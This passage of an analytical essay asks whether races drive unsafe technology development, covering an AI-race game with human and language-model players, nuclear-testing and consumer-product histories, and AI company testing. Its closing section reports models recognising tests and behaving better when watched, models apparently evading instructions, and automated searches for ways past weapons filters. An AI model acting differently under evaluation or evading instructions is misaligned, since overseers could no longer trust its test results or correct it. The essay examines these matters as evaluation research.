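*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, by Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han, reports a more direct test, in which players knew the danger from the start. Online participants played in pairs, each as a company developing a technology. In every round, both chose at the same time between safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds. After the fifth, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last, so the expected length was nine rounds.

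The player with the most steps at the end won 100 points, and a tie split the prize. In each round, players also earned 1 point each if both played safe and 2 each if both played unsafe. If only one played unsafe, that player earned 2.4 and the other 0.6. Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback, which wiped out everything that player had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. The instructions explained this rule, and the screen showed both players their current risk in every round. Players had to pass a comprehension test before starting.

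The rules make it possible to calculate what a player could expect from a nine-round race.

| What the player and the rival do | Maximum risk of 10 percent | Maximum risk of 60 percent | Maximum risk of 90 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Player unsafe once, rival always safe | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| Player always unsafe, rival always safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Both always unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
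| Player always safe, rival always unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |

A single unsafe move against a safe rival would win the whole prize, and even when the maximum risk is 90 percent, that move has only a 10 percent chance of causing a setback. Some unsafe play is therefore tempting at all three maximum risks, although constant unsafe play is ruinous at the higher ones.

Domingos and Han recruited 471 people, of whom 340 finished. Most of the others ran out of time or failed the comprehension test. The main analysis covers 2,888 choices made from the second round onwards by 338 people in 172 pairs. Participants chose unsafe development 64 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and 56 percent of the time when it was either 60 or 90 percent.

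The researchers preregistered two main predictions, and both failed. They expected players to be safer at a maximum risk of 90 percent than at 60, but found almost no difference. They also expected people's general willingness to take risks, measured by a choice of gambles before the race, to predict unsafe play, but it did not. The 10 percent group, which they added after seeing how people behaved, played unsafe significantly more often than the other two, so participants responded to the danger to some extent.

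The paper's title refers to results from analyses that Domingos and Han had not planned. The clearest result is that, among players who had just played safe in an even race, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just played unsafe. This fits the idea that unsafe behaviour spreads between competitors, but the link may not be wholly causal, because both players' earlier choices shaped the race.

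The evidence on falling behind is weaker. When both players had just played safe, a player's odds of choosing unsafe were about a third higher for each step they were behind. This result was only just statistically significant, and it was no longer significant when the researchers left out players' first moves. Among players who had just played unsafe against a safe rival, the estimated effect was the opposite, and those further ahead were somewhat more likely to play unsafe again. In the type of analysis the researchers had planned in advance, the effects of the rival's last move and of falling behind were both just short of statistical significance.

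The experiment shows that people often choose a fast, unsafe option in a race when they know the risk. It does not show how much of this behaviour competition caused, because nobody did the same task without a rival. The winner's setback also did not affect the loser, who kept what they had earned, whereas a disaster in a technology race would hurt both.

### The same race with language models as players

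In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) ran the same game with language models playing both companies in each race. The seven models differed widely in how often they chose unsafe development over the first five rounds.

| Player | Unsafe choices in the first five rounds |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17 percent |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22 percent |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33 percent |
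| GPT-5.4-nano | 54 percent |
| Human participants | 56 percent |
| Three Gemini models | 73 to 83 percent |

All the players had the same rules and rewards, so incentives alone cannot explain the differences in how they played. Claude Opus 5 almost always played unsafe when the maximum risk was 10 percent and almost never did when it was 90 percent. People responded much less sharply to the risk, and their choices depended mainly on what their rival had just done. GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average, but its choices followed no clear pattern.

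Instructions also had a large effect. In a separate set of races, Pham and colleagues varied the description of the company's executive from cautious to bold about taking risks. The boldest description raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points over the most cautious one, depending on the model. People's willingness to take risks in the gambles, by contrast, was almost unrelated to how they raced.

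A model can choose a legal move without understanding the game. To check for this, the researchers questioned a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but updated the state of the race correctly only 22 percent of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17 percent of the time. It could repeat the stated risk without being able to work out what the risk meant for its choice. The test does not show how well the seven larger or newer models understood the game, and the study would have been more informative if the researchers had questioned them too.

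The researchers also gave the player a card that set out how each choice would affect its immediate payoff, progress and private risk. Unsafe play rose from 52 to 61 percent. The ranges of uncertainty around these figures overlap, so the increase may be partly chance, but the card did not make the player more careful. In this game unsafe development always gives a higher payoff in the current round, and a card that spells this out may draw attention to the reward as well as the risk.

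The study describes its findings as exploratory, and they apply to particular models given particular prompts. They are weak evidence of how the people who run AI companies would behave. They are useful here mainly because they show that players who face the same rewards and receive the same statement of the risk can still behave very differently, which a theory based only on incentives would not explain.

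### Incentives and ignorance together

The race experiment and the models of rival states partly support the first account. Racers can know the odds and still take the risk, and telling them more can sometimes make them bolder. But the researchers removed ignorance of the danger before the race began, so this evidence cannot show that ignorance matters less than incentives in real races. It shows that incentives are enough to cause unsafe behaviour, but not how often ignorance also causes it.

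The threshold experiments suggest that ignorance matters a great deal in some conditions. People with strong reasons to avoid a disaster failed to do so when they did not know where it began. Uncertainty about the threshold changed their incentives by giving each person a reason to contribute less to preventing the disaster. There may therefore be no general answer to whether incentives or ignorance causes the harm. It is more useful to ask how much a given piece of knowledge would change what a racer gains by being careful.

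None of these experiments let the race affect what people found out. To do that, an experiment would have to make players discover the danger themselves. For example, players could choose in each round to move fast, move slowly, or test their technology. Some versions of the technology would contain a hidden fault that could wipe out both players' earnings. Players could discover the fault before that happened, either by testing the technology or by using it.

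Half of the players would race a rival for a prize. The other half would do the same task alone, with pay set so that both groups could earn similar amounts. In each half, some players would learn about the fault from the instructions and others would have to find it. The experimenters would also pay players for accurate estimates of the danger, to separate players' beliefs from their choices. The five accounts predict different results.

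| Account | What players with a rival would do, compared with players alone |
|---|---|
| Rivals see the danger and accept it | Estimate the danger equally well but take more risk |
| Competition hides the danger | Test less and give lower estimates of the danger |
| Complex systems defeat foresight | Miss the fault about as often |
| People learn about harm by building and using | Find the fault sooner by moving fast |
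| A shared danger restrains rivals | Slow down once both have seen the fault |

Several of these could be true at once. For example, players might test less because they had a rival, then slow down once the fault appeared. The group told about the fault in the instructions would show how much risk people accept knowingly, and comparing that group with the others would show how much risk ignorance adds.

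The experiment would not have to be very large. Suppose 60 percent of players working alone found the fault, compared with 45 percent of racing pairs. The experimenters would need about 170 players alone and 170 pairs to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level. Domingos and Han had 172 pairs in total, divided among three levels of risk.

The hardest part would be asking players about the fault without revealing it. A player asked to estimate the chance of a hidden fault learns that there may be one, which is the problem Li raised about testing for unawareness. The experimenters could instead ask players to list everything that might end the race early, and save specific questions for afterwards. Even then, the fault would be one that somebody had already thought of and that players could find within an hour. The experiment could show whether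 competition makes people look less carefully, but it would be much less informative about dangers that careful people would also miss.

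## Would past harms have been foreseen without a race?

Historical dangers were not planted by experimenters. Some came from technologies that rivals raced to build, and others from products whose makers had ordinary competitors but no rival trying to finish the same invention first. If racing makes people slower to see harm, they should have recognised the harms from raced technologies later than the harms from the other products. The four cases with a race all involve nuclear weapons, and the three without one are leaded petrol, refrigerant gases and the drug thalidomide.

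### The fear of igniting the atmosphere

Teller raised the most extreme danger early and from inside the project. He thought a fission bomb might heat the air or sea enough to start self-sustaining fusion. Hackaday's *Why Nuclear Bombs Can't Set the World on Fire* (2023) dates his fear to 1942, three years before anyone had a bomb to test. According to Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, he took the idea to other physicists, including Hans Bethe, who headed the project's theoretical division.

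The physicists compared how fast fusion would heat the air with how fast the hot air would lose energy as radiation, which escapes because air is transparent. The reaction could spread only if the heating was faster. Teller and two colleagues set out this argument in a secret report in August 1946, a year after the Trinity test, though some accounts wrongly date the report before the test. Even assuming that nitrogen nuclei fused far more readily than anyone expected, they found that the air would lose energy faster than fusion heated it. But they ended by asking for more work, because the argument was complex and had little experimental support.

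Before Trinity the physicists knew even less. Teller wrote to Enrico Fermi in October 1945 that the risk had been greater at the first test, because the conclusions then rested on longer extrapolations from known facts. He was then promoting the hydrogen bomb, so he had a reason to make the newer calculations look solid by comparison. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reports that physicists already knew ignition was impossible when Fermi jokingly took bets on it before the test. But James Conant, a senior administrator of the project, briefly thought the atmosphere had caught fire when the flash lasted longer than he expected.

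The race with Germany did not stop anyone from thinking of the danger. Secrecy kept the calculation of that danger from everyone except insiders. Early in 1946, after three bombs had exploded, the physicist Percy Bridgman, who admitted he knew little nuclear physics, objected that no such argument could justify even a slight risk of so large a catastrophe. A much firmer answer came in 1979, when two American weapons scientists calculated that the oceans could burn only if they held twenty times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and were ignited by a bomb of 20 million megatons.

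### What the planners of Castle Bravo knew

The Castle Bravo test of 1 March 1954 harmed people whom insiders had meant to protect, and it was the kind of harm they had worried about. The fullest account is Kunkle and Ristvet's *Castle Bravo* (2013). They worked for Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, and for a US defence agency, so they had some institutional reason to judge the planners kindly. They also cite many of the planners' own documents.

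As early as 1947, Reines's *Radioactive Pollution of the Earth's Atmosphere* estimated the contamination that fallout from large numbers of atomic bombs would cause. Before Mike, the first full hydrogen bomb test, in November 1952, American planners evacuated the test atoll and the nearest inhabited atoll. They also met to discuss whether the explosion might start a tsunami, and had two scientists study whether its dust might cool the Earth.

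Mike released 10.4 megatons, but searchers looking for its fallout accounted for only about 5 percent of the debris. Many planners concluded that the rest had stayed high in the stratosphere, where it would disperse and lose most of its radioactivity before coming down. They now saw the earlier precautions as excessive. Partly because of budget cuts, the written policy for the next test series was to make every effort to avoid evacuating islanders.

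In August 1953, the Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear bomb that an aircraft could carry, whereas America's Mike device had weighed 80,000 pounds and filled a three-storey building. The American government ordered that a usable weapon be ready as soon as possible. Bravo, which took place 16 months after Mike, became the most important test of that programme.

Bravo's designers expected a yield of about 6 megatons but got 15, according to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014). The fuel contained two forms of lithium. The designers relied on lithium-6 to produce tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily, and in the usual account they treated lithium-7 as inert. But a fast neutron can split lithium-7 into helium and tritium and release a neutron that can cause further reactions, so the lithium-7 also fueled the explosion.

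The designers could perhaps have known this. Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, find that researchers showed little interest before 1953 in how lithium behaved at the relevant neutron energy, probably in part because suitable neutron sources were scarce. One of the first journal papers on the subject appeared on the day of the test. Its estimate for one way of making tritium from lithium-7 was about a seventh of the modern value. By July Los Alamos had its own estimate, drawn mostly from existing measurements that apparently nobody had combined until the explosion prompted them to.

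Yet the size of the explosion was not a complete surprise. Kunkle and Ristvet report that the test's scientific staff had asked the designers for an upper limit on the yield, and that a message of 18 February 1954 gave one as high as 15 megatons. The commander of the scientific group used an even larger figure to set safe distances for aircraft. This left a margin for errors he could not identify in advance, which is about all anyone can do about unawareness.

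### Why the fallout forecast failed

Kunkle and Ristvet argue that Bravo's extra yield did not cause the fallout on inhabited islands. The forecasters had assumed that dangerous debris would come from a column 15 miles wide, up to the base of the stratosphere. The real cloud spread across the stratosphere to a width of about 100 miles, covering about 44 times the area. It carried an estimated ten million tons of pulverised coral, much of it in grains too heavy to stay up. A 7-megaton test the following month made a cloud 45 miles wide within ten minutes, so Bravo would probably have contaminated the islands even at its planned yield.

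As a precaution, the forecasters doubled the time during which they expected dangerous fallout, from 6 hours to 12, and allowed for smaller particles and more sideways spreading than earlier tests had suggested. But they were wrong about the shape of the source, and these margins did not cover that mistake.

Some people had come closer to foreseeing the danger. In July 1953 Harold Plank, who had directed the aircraft that sampled Mike's cloud, reported possible fallout from the top of the cloud. In November an air force officer, Norair Lulejian, estimated that a very large bomb detonated at ground level could expose people 30 to 40 miles downwind to a potentially lethal dose of radiation. That year the head of the Los Alamos health division also warned that nobody could be sure the fallout would miss inhabited islands. The task force responded by making evacuation plans, but these were for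 use after the explosion.

Other warnings were wrong. Commander Elbert Pate, the task force's weather officer, thought very large explosions might set off storms, but colleagues persuaded him to withdraw his report. Later measurements supported the colleagues. Pate was also so sure the stratosphere would trap the debris that he wanted to relax the rule about wind direction, but the task force refused. Anyone reading the planners' mail in 1953 would have had to pick out Plank's warning from others about storms, a tsunami and the cooling of the Earth. Perrow made the same point about the regulator's 2,000 incident reports a year.

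About 665 islanders received too much radiation. The National Security Archive's *Castle BRAVO at 70* counts more than 230 people evacuated from three atolls, including 28 American servicemen. The ash also fell on the 23 crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon, which was outside the zone the Americans had closed to shipping. Its radio operator died that September, and American and Japanese doctors disagreed about how much his treatment was to blame. *Castle BRAVO at 70* also repeats a projection that attributes 55 percent of cancers among the 82 people on the two worst-affected atolls to nuclear testing.

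Documents show that the Americans were in a hurry, but not that anyone would have corrected the cloud model with another year to work on it, although a second careful search for Mike's missing debris might have helped. Secrecy probably did some damage, because only 45 people could receive a copy of Lulejian's report and its classification limited who could argue with the forecasters. Merril Eisenbud, who ran the laboratory that monitored fallout, later said the authorities had recalled the report soon after he received it. Kunkle and Ristvet found no sign of a recall and suggest that someone had lent him a copy and wanted it back.

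The race most clearly affected what the Americans chose to do. They needed detailed measurements quickly, so they fired Bravo on a reef, where pipes more than half a mile long could connect it to instruments. Dropping it from the air would have produced much less fallout but also less information. The schedule also made them miss somewhat more favourable winds on 27 February. The equipment was ready by then, but their orders forbade a test before 1 March.

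### An explosion in space

In July 1962, in a test called Starfish Prime, the United States exploded a 1.4 megaton bomb 250 miles above the Pacific. National Geographic's *Why the U.S. once set off a nuclear bomb in space* describes disrupted radio stations, an emergency siren going off and streetlights failing in Hawaii, about 900 miles away. The explosion sent out a pulse of electromagnetic energy, which power lines picked up as an aerial would. The pulse was so much stronger than the scientists expected that many of their instruments went off the scale.

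Electrons from the explosion also became trapped in the Earth's magnetic field, where satellites flew through them for months. The American Physical Society reports that the test damaged at least a third of the 24 satellites then in orbit, including Ariel 1, Britain's first satellite.

In this case too, someone inside the weapons program had described the mechanism before the accident. In 1957 Nicholas Christofilos, a physicist at the Livermore weapons laboratory, proposed using nuclear explosions to trap electrons in Earth's magnetic field, in the hope of disabling enemy missiles. In 1958 the United States exploded three small nuclear bombs over the South Atlantic and confirmed that the electrons became trapped. The planners of Starfish Prime therefore knew the mechanism but misjudged how strong the effect would be and how long it would last. They were working fast because the Soviet Union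 had resumed testing in September 1961 after a pause of almost three years. But a better estimate would have been hard to get without a large explosion in space, and it is unclear what they would have done with more time.

### Nuclear winter

The largest danger of nuclear war, its effect on the climate, went unrecognised for 37 years after the first bombs. Two papers then described it, both by scientists who did not work for a weapons programme. The atmospheric chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks suggested in *The Atmosphere after a Nuclear War* (1982) that smoke from burning forests, cities and oil fields could darken the sky for weeks. Richard Turco and four colleagues, including the astronomer Carl Sagan, calculated in *Nuclear Winter* (1983) that a large war could send temperatures far inland well below freezing, even in summer.

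Kunkle and Ristvet credit insiders with the theory because they regard the 1952 study of Mike's dust as its first description. That study found no appreciable chance of a change in climate, but it considered particles thrown up by a bomb on a coral island. The later theory depends on soot from fires, which absorbs sunlight. The US National Academy of Sciences also omitted smoke from its 1975 review of the worldwide effects of a nuclear war, which examined dust and damage to the ozone layer.

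American war planners already had part of the knowledge they needed to foresee fire damage from nuclear weapons, because bombers had set whole cities on fire in the 1940s. They still left fire out of their damage estimates for decades. The political scientist Lynn Eden, in *Whole World on Fire* (2004), traces the omission to methods that came from wartime work on blast and to organisations that employed blast experts, who thought fire too unpredictable to calculate. Secrecy may have protected this habit from outside criticism. Rivalry with the Soviet Union did not obviously create it, since a planner who wanted to win had reason to count all the damage a bomb could do.

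The calculation also required computer models of how particles affect sunlight and temperature, which scientists did not develop until the 1960s and 1970s.

Researchers still disagree about how severe a nuclear winter would be. More detailed models soon gave milder results than those of 1983. In 2007 Alan Robock and colleagues found that even a hundred Hiroshima-sized bombs, used in a war between India and Pakistan, could cool the world by more than one degree Celsius for several years. A Los Alamos group led by Jon Reisner replied in 2018 that little of the soot would rise high enough to last. In *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), the US National Academies examined each step from the choice of targets through fires and smoke to the effects on harvests and societies. They found large uncertainties at every step, especially in how much would burn and how high the soot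 would rise, and recommended that research groups compare their models systematically.

### Three products without a race

The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (two volumes, 2001 and 2013) collects histories of environmental and health hazards, including leaded petrol and the gases that damaged the ozone layer. Its main finding is that people often ignored warnings for years, even prominent ones.

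Thomas Midgley, a chemist at General Motors, discovered in 1921 that a lead compound stopped engines knocking. In October 1922 William Mansfield Clark, a scientist in the US Public Health Service, warned his superiors that leaded petrol could be a serious threat to public health. It went on sale in February 1923. Existing knowledge was enough for Clark's warning, since physicians had known for centuries that lead was a poison, and Midgley fell ill from it. Armstrong's view that nobody in the 1920s could properly check the safety of leaded petrol is true of low doses in city air, but it does not explain why the company went ahead before anyone had tried to check.

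David Rosner and Gerald Markowitz, in *A "Gift of God"?* (1985), document what happened next. General Motors paid for a study by the US Bureau of Mines, which agreed to avoid the word "lead" and later to let the company approve the results before publication. In 1924 five workers died at a refinery in New Jersey that made the compound. An official committee found no good grounds for a ban but called for further research, and industry-funded scientists did most of that research for decades. The company controlled information in ways that resemble wartime secrecy, although no rival was about to launch leaded petrol first.

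Midgley also developed chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, which went on sale around 1930 as refrigerants. They were safer than the gases they replaced, which could poison people or catch fire. CFCs hardly react with anything, so they last long enough to drift into the stratosphere. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland pointed out in 1974 that sunlight there breaks them up and releases chlorine, which destroys ozone.

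That was 44 years after the first sales. Chemists had known since early in the century that chlorine could break down ozone, but nobody measured CFCs in the open air until James Lovelock did in the early 1970s, and he wrote in 1973 that they posed no conceivable hazard. Molina and Rowland did not foresee the severe loss of ozone over Antarctica every spring, which British scientists reported in 1985. No model had predicted it, because the models left out the reactions on the surface of ice clouds that it depended on.

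The German company Grünenthal began selling thalidomide in October 1957 as a safe sedative. Doctors began reporting nerve damage in 1959, but the company was slow to accept that the drug caused it. In November 1961 Widukind Lenz, a children's doctor in Hamburg, told Grünenthal that he suspected the drug of causing severe malformations in babies, and the company withdrew it from the German market within two weeks. William McBride, an Australian obstetrician, published the same suspicion in December. By then thalidomide had harmed about 10,000 children. The first was born on Christmas Day 1956, before the drug was on sale, to a Grünenthal employee and his wife, who had taken samples of it.

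Some companies were already testing drugs on pregnant animals in the 1950s, so Grünenthal could have done the same. It might have learned little, because rats, the usual choice, are fairly resistant to thalidomide. In the United States, Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the drug regulator, kept the drug off the market. She first refused it in 1960 because she thought the evidence of safety was poor, not because she had predicted the malformations. The nerve damage then made her more suspicious.

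### Comparing the cases

| Danger | Race | First use | First statement of the harm | Did the necessary knowledge exist? | Evidence that haste or secrecy delayed foresight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Igniting the atmosphere | Yes | 1945 | 1942, inside (Teller) | Enough to raise the question | None, though outsiders could not check the answer |
| Distant fallout from very large bombs | Yes | 1952 | By 1952, inside (Mike's planners), and again in 1953 | Mostly | Haste and restricted reports, with an uncertain effect |
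| Electrons from Starfish Prime | Yes | 1962 | 1957, inside (Christofilos) | The mechanism, but not its strength | Haste, with no known effect |
| Nuclear winter | Yes | 1945 | 1982, outside (Crutzen and Birks) | City fires by the 1940s, climate models by the 1970s | Indirect at most |
| Leaded petrol | No | 1923 | 1922, outside (Clark) | Yes | Company control of research, after the first warning |
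| CFCs and ozone | No | About 1930 | 1974, outside (Molina and Rowland) | The chemistry, but not the measurements | None known |
| Thalidomide and birth defects | No | 1957 | 1961, outside (Lenz) | Test methods, but not reliable ones | Slow response to reports of nerve damage |

Someone stated the danger before first use in three of the four cases with a race and in one of the three without. This is weak evidence that racing improved foresight, because if racing had no effect, a split at least this favourable to the racers would still occur by chance 37 percent of the time. The count also depends on interpretation. Christofilos was describing a weapon, so a stricter judge might say that nobody had foreseen the damage to friendly satellites, which would lower the count for cases with a race to two of four.

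Bombs also differ from refrigerators in that everyone knows they are dangerous, so governments pay scientists to study their effects. Nobody at General Motors had the job of studying what a stable gas might do 15 miles up. A country building hydrogen bombs without a race would presumably have studied their effects too.

The choice of cases also biases the comparison. Most are famous because people came to harm, and the two exceptions because the harm would have been immense. Suppose racers and non-racers each face 100 dangers and foresee 80 of them. The non-racers prevent 60 of those 80, while the racers, who have more to lose by stopping, prevent only 20. A historian who studies the remaining disasters will find that someone foresaw 20 of the non-racers' 40 (50 percent) and 60 of the racers' 80 (75 percent). The racers will seem more far-sighted, when they were only more willing to take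 the risk. If rivals see danger and accept it, as under the first account, then an unusual number of the recorded disasters from races should be ones that somebody predicted, and this is roughly the pattern in the table.

Nuclear winter and ozone depletion make a more useful pair. The risk of nuclear winter came from the most intense arms race in history, while ozone depletion came from an ordinary consumer product. People took 37 years to recognise the risk of nuclear winter and 44 to recognise the threat to ozone, and the two discoveries came within eight years of each other. Crutzen worked on both problems, having shown in 1970 how another group of gases destroys ozone. Both discoveries depended on a science of the upper atmosphere that hardly existed before the 1960s. This favours the third account, in which people cannot foresee some harms until other fields advance, whether or not there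 is a race. It also fits Collingridge's point about timing, because by the time people recognised these harms, the world had tens of thousands of warheads and hundreds of millions of refrigerators.

The planners evacuated an atoll before Mike, when they knew least about fallout, but none before Bravo, a later test in the same race, when they had Mike's result to go on. They had learned from using the technology, as the fourth account recommends, but drew the wrong lesson. More time between the tests might have let someone correct it. This is the best evidence in the seven cases that a race made a danger harder to see, though it still depends on a guess about what people would have done with the time.

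Even a clear difference between the two groups would not isolate the effect of competition. General Motors, the makers of CFCs and Grünenthal were all under pressure to sell, and the bomb programme had contractors and budgets as well as an enemy. The table therefore compares a race for priority with ordinary commercial pressure, and includes no cases of people working without pressure. The cases do not fit a simple rule in either direction, because racers sometimes foresaw harms years ahead, and companies with no race to win sometimes missed a harm for decades or ignored one they had heard about.

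### What a fair sample would look like

A better study would choose its technologies before checking which ones caused harm. Researchers could draw them at random from lists made at the time, such as patents, new drug applications, registers of industrial chemicals and schedules of weapons tests. The sample would then include harmless products, dangerous ones, and dangers that people spotted and avoided.

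One team would judge how intense each race was from the number of rivals and the reward for arriving first, without knowing how the technology turned out. A second team would search the archives for every warning, including those that proved wrong. The false alarms are needed to tell whether a group that predicted most of its disasters was perceptive or just predicted everything. False alarms may be rarer than people think. In the second volume of *Late lessons*, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 supposed false alarms about health or the environment and judged that only four of the alarms were needless. But they began with cases that someone had already called false alarms, so their count doesn't show how often warnings in general come true.

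The study would also have to follow each technology for the same length of time. A harm that takes 44 years to notice would be missing from any record that stopped after 30. For technologies with no known harm at the end, the researchers could record only that nobody had found one yet.

Drugs may be the easiest place to start, because companies race to develop some of them while others have no close rival, and all pass through the same regulator and leave similar records. Researchers could compare the two groups by how much each company knew about side effects before approval and how many emerged later.

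Such a study would need to be large. If developers without a race foresaw half of the serious harms and racers foresaw 30 percent, researchers would need about 93 harmful technologies in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. They would have to study more than 900 technologies in each group if one in ten did serious harm. The history of nuclear weapons could supply only a handful, and these would not be independent because the same laboratories and many of the same people worked on all of them.

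## Do AI companies test and understand less because they compete?

AI companies provide more current evidence than the nuclear archives because they publish some of what they know about their systems while they are still racing. A company that skips a test knows less about its system. This would support the view that competition keeps companies from seeing the danger, but only if someone could show that the company would have run the test if it had no rivals. A company that runs the test, gets a worrying result and releases the system anyway would not support that view, because it is being less careful even though it knows about the danger.

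### What developers know about their systems

Amodei wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025) that AI developers do not understand how the systems they build work. Engineers write ordinary software line by line, but a language model gets its abilities from training, which adjusts billions of numbers. Developers can look at every number and still not know why the model produced one word rather than another. This makes harmful behaviour hard to predict or rule out.

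Interpretability researchers try to understand a model's internal workings. A model stores more concepts than it has neurons, so most neurons respond to a mix of unrelated ones. Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere found a way to identify combinations of neurons that match recognisable concepts, and found over 30 million of these "features" in a medium-sized model, Claude 3 Sonnet. Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more, in which case the researchers had found about 3 percent at most. They had also traced a few chains of features. For example, when someone asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the feature for Dallas activates one for Texas, which helps activate one for Austin.

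In one exercise, a team planted a fault in a model and several other teams found it, some using interpretability tools. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027. Amodei said he would bet strongly on interpretability becoming a dependable way to diagnose even very advanced AI within five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035. But he thought that AI equal to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027.

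By 2026 Anthropic was treating interpretability as one check among several. In the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company promises to combine interpretability with other tests once its models can automate AI research. In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, it calls it "very unlikely" that its models have severe hidden flaws that affect their behaviour everywhere. It bases this on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, a review of how it trained the current models, and direct assessments. It also says it could be wrong if the models have more hidden abilities than it believes, change suddenly as they grow, or recognise tests more often than it thinks. Its case combines several kinds of indirect evidence and still falls some way short of the "brain scan" Amodei hoped for.

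Amodei also wrote in 2025 that nobody had seen solid evidence of deception or power-seeking by AI in real-world conditions. In November 2026, the Associated Press referred to recent cases of models that appeared to evade human instructions (*Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, WPXI).

### Why passing a test can prove little

Some models can tell a test from real use. Anthropic's September 2025 system card, which describes the abilities and risks of Claude Sonnet 4.5, reported that in about 13 percent of conversations with an automated tester, the model said it suspected it was being tested. When researchers suppressed the internal features linked to this suspicion, the model behaved somewhat worse in some tests, so recognising the tests had probably improved its results.

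Suppose a model would do something harmful in 5 percent of real tasks, but recognises 80 percent of tests and behaves well in those. Testers will see harm in only 1 percent of tests, or about 10 failures in 1,000 tests instead of 50. Running 10,000 tests would only make them more confident in the wrong figure. A longer testing period helps if they use it to build tests that the model cannot recognise.

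Testers can also miss things a model can do. Anthropic (2026) admits in its history of its safety policy that some of its 2024 tests left out basic techniques, such as letting the model try many times and keeping the best answer. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 10 percent of attempts, a tester who tries once will probably see it fail. A criminal who tries ten times has about a 65 percent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.9^10). Anthropic thought it had probably not underestimated its models by much.

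Even careful tests may not give a clear answer. From 2023 Anthropic promised to add stronger safeguards whenever a model reached certain levels of capability, but it often could not tell whether a model had reached them. When it revised the policy in February 2026, it said that its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge (Anthropic, 2026). It could therefore no longer argue that the risk of their helping to make weapons was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and stronger models were available by the time such studies finished. In the same month it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet automate AI research to the level set in its policy, but said that this was becoming harder to rule out and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like.

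People outside the companies have also misjudged the technology. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert expected AI to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030. The median "superforecaster", someone with an unusually good record of prediction, expected it in 2035. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached it in July 2025. The forecasters were not selling a product or competing with a rival, so a race cannot easily explain their error. The error fits the third account, as does the difficulty of telling what a test result means. Much of the companies' ignorance would probably remain if they had no competitors.

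### How long companies test

The best-known evidence that rivalry cuts testing short is a *Financial Times* report of April 2025 about OpenAI. According to The Decoder's summary, *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, testers had six months with GPT-4 but only days with a later model, o3. People involved in the work said the tests were less thorough and had too few resources. Sources said that OpenAI wanted to keep pace with competitors such as Meta, Google and xAI.

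Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, replied that automation had made testing more efficient and that the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the report, a spokesperson pointed to the company's updated safety framework. One of the o3 testers, quoted by Outsource Accelerator, called the haste reckless but gave a different reason for it: "Because there is more demand for it, they want it out faster." A company without rivals would also hurry to sell a popular product.

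The comparison between GPT-4 and o3 is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a company may have good reason to test some models longer than others. Suppose it always tests a major new model for 120 days and a minor update for 20. If three quarters of its releases are major, testing averages 95 days. If it later switches to frequent updates and only a quarter are major, the average falls to 45 days, even though it tests each kind of model for as long as before. Rivals may have caused the switch, but the shorter average would not show that they made the company less thorough.

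OpenAI's point about automation is plausible for some tests. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method that would find ways past its chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as everyone in its public bug bounty programme combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company reached this goal with an automated system in October, almost three months early. Anthropic graded its own work, but the result suggests that software can replace many weeks of human effort. It can't do the same for a laboratory trial or a year-long study of how people's use of a model changes.

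The tests that OpenAI reportedly left out are better evidence of lost understanding than the shorter schedule is, because other tests, however efficient, could not fully replace them. The company had committed to fine-tuning models (training them further on specialised material) to find out how much they could help someone determined to make a biological weapon. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had done this only with older, less capable models. The safety report for o3-mini gave a result for the older GPT-4o and none for newer models. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, warned that the company might be underestimating the worst risks.

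Poor organisation, which can occur in any large company, may also be to blame. A former OpenAI employee told Obsolete that information about safety procedures was so siloed that even staff could not be sure which promises the company had made, whether it had kept them or who was responsible for them.

A company's own safety rule can cause rushed testing, even when no rival sets the deadline. In its first safety policy, Anthropic required itself to complete a full round of tests every three months. The company extended this to six months in October 2024 because the short cycle had pushed its teams to test often instead of thoroughly. It had finished one round three days late and said the extra days had improved the tests.

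Rapid progress can also leave a company knowing less about its newest model even if it tests for as long as before. Anthropic let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, study its internal data and interview its staff. In the autumn of 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the change to help from AI. If a study takes eight months and a new generation of models arrives every eight months, the results are one generation out of date when they appear, or two if progress doubles in speed. Insofar as racing speeds up development, it reduces understanding in a way that figures on testing time would not show.

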